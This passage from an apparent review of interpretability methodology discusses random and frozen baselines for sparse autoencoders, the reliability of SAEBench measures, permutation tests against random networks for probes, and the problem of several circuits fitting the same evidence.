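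The most successful version is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature. But it can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal. When the team raised the minimum cosine with the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that maximum of 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely frozen directions it was about 0.55.

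The experiments still show that respectable scores are easy to get. Guessing gives 0.50 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder achieved almost 90% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing without learning any directions. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report how much the new design differs from them on each measure.

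### Are the SAE benchmarks reliable?

Scores that barely differ between trained and random SAEs may be measuring the wrong thing or be too noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The study repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and used artificial data to check whether better SAEs got better scores.

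Two measures failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one concept and checks whether other concepts are left intact. Its score often fell as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained, which implied that untrained SAEs were better. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both measures.

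Korznikov and colleagues used neither of these two worst measures, but noise does affect their probing comparison. Chanin estimates that two single runs of that test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the main gap they reported was about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.026. With data this noisy, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

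A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure in the study. Its threshold is only 0.004, so repeating the frozen comparison with it would be much more informative. However, even this test was poor at distinguishing similar versions of one design.

Chanin responds to the random baselines by calling for better tests, and believes SAE benchmarking is solvable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, also cite the random baselines as a reason to look beyond reconstruction, and try to repair SAEs instead of abandoning them. They test whether a feature active on a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. For rare features in TopK SAEs, the chance of staying active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when they raised the number of active features per word from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction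 improved.

The cause was competition for a limited number of places in the active set. A rare feature often barely makes it in, so a small change in wording lets another feature take its place. A training objective aimed at these close cases raised the figure for rare features by 8.83 percentage points. This makes SAEs more dependable, but it does not fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because a random direction may also respond consistently to reworded text.

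### Testing an explanation against a stated alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general rule for all these methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots that some passed by chance, and a routine statistical correction would have removed them.

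According to the paper, interpretability methods produce dead salmon results whenever they find a convincing explanation in a system known to contain nothing of the kind. The proposed remedy is to state a random alternative in advance and apply the same method to many copies of it. With B random networks, the probability of getting such a good score by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

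If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The paper applies this test to probes. Probes trained to recognize positive and negative film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers.

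A third experiment kept the trained representations of the words and randomized only the layers after them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the last layers, probes predicted location clearly better from the trained model than from the randomized one, so the trained layers did add geographical structure.

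The choice of random alternative determines what a test can show. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the word representations and randomizing the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. The paper also suggests shuffled labels and partly trained networks, and recommends that researchers report which alternative they used.

### When several explanations fit

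The paper calls correcting dead salmon results "a low bar". Comparing an explanation with a random alternative can show that it reflects something about the trained network, but not that it is the only explanation that fits. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data cannot determine its value. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which the same importance scores fit models that behave differently.

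In a tiny example network, the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit, the part of the network that computes the output, and tests each candidate by setting all units outside it to zero.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
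| Circuit is A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit is B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit is A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Comparing them with a random network would not distinguish them, because all three would outperform it equally. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the correct circuit and leaves the other two tied. Only forcing individual units to new values shows that both units are part of the mechanism.

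In a large network, nobody knows in advance which units can compensate for each other, so finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem. If the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them, not just the one their method produced. It also recommends that they estimate uncertainty and state what the explanation is supposed to predict. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

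One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper argues in response that many fixes so far, such as restrained probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time.

### Are causal methods more falsifiable?

The example suggests that researchers should intervene in a network instead of only observing it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard. An experiment can disprove the claim that "strengthening this feature makes the model refuse", but a heat map of what a model attends to may not yield any prediction to test.

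They see three common weaknesses. Changing a feature often affects several behaviors, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can seem to control the same behavior. For example, Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE feature for refusing requests, identified in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues conclude that causal interpretations are often unfalsifiable, but this confuses claims that fail a test with claims that no test could refute, which are scientifically worse. The claim about the refusal feature was falsifiable, and the web text showed that it did not hold generally. The third weakness that Lee and colleagues identify is more serious, because an experiment that supports several incompatible explanations refutes none of them.

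They illustrate it with a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. If a neuron controls the masculine form and every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Intervening on the neuron doesn't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same effect on the output. The researcher needs inputs that separate them, such as a man who is not a doctor.

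*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more skeptical of causal methods. It cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can generally find such matches in random networks too. Researchers therefore need to test interventions against a random alternative, just as they do probes.

### What is routine and what is only urged?

Control tasks for probes come closest to being an established habit. The two 2026 papers that used them on their own probes report them in appendices as ordinary checks, without arguing for their use. Two examples are too few to show how common the practice is, but these researchers tested their own results, whereas in 2018 critics had to apply the randomization test to other people's methods.

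Random baselines for SAEs were not yet routine. Heap and colleagues called for making them so in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues proposed a protocol for new designs a year later, which suggests that most papers still left them out. Computing time is a weak excuse at the scale of these studies. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the three baselines would add a day and a half. For methods that need no retraining, some random alternatives need at most one pass through the network.

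The more demanding proposals, such as reporting every explanation that fits, are still only recommendations, so interpretability is behind image defense research, where nearly every new defense by 2020 came with at least an attempt at an adaptive attack. Interpretability also has no equivalent of an adaptive attack, because a designer who knows the frozen baselines in advance could tune an SAE to beat them.
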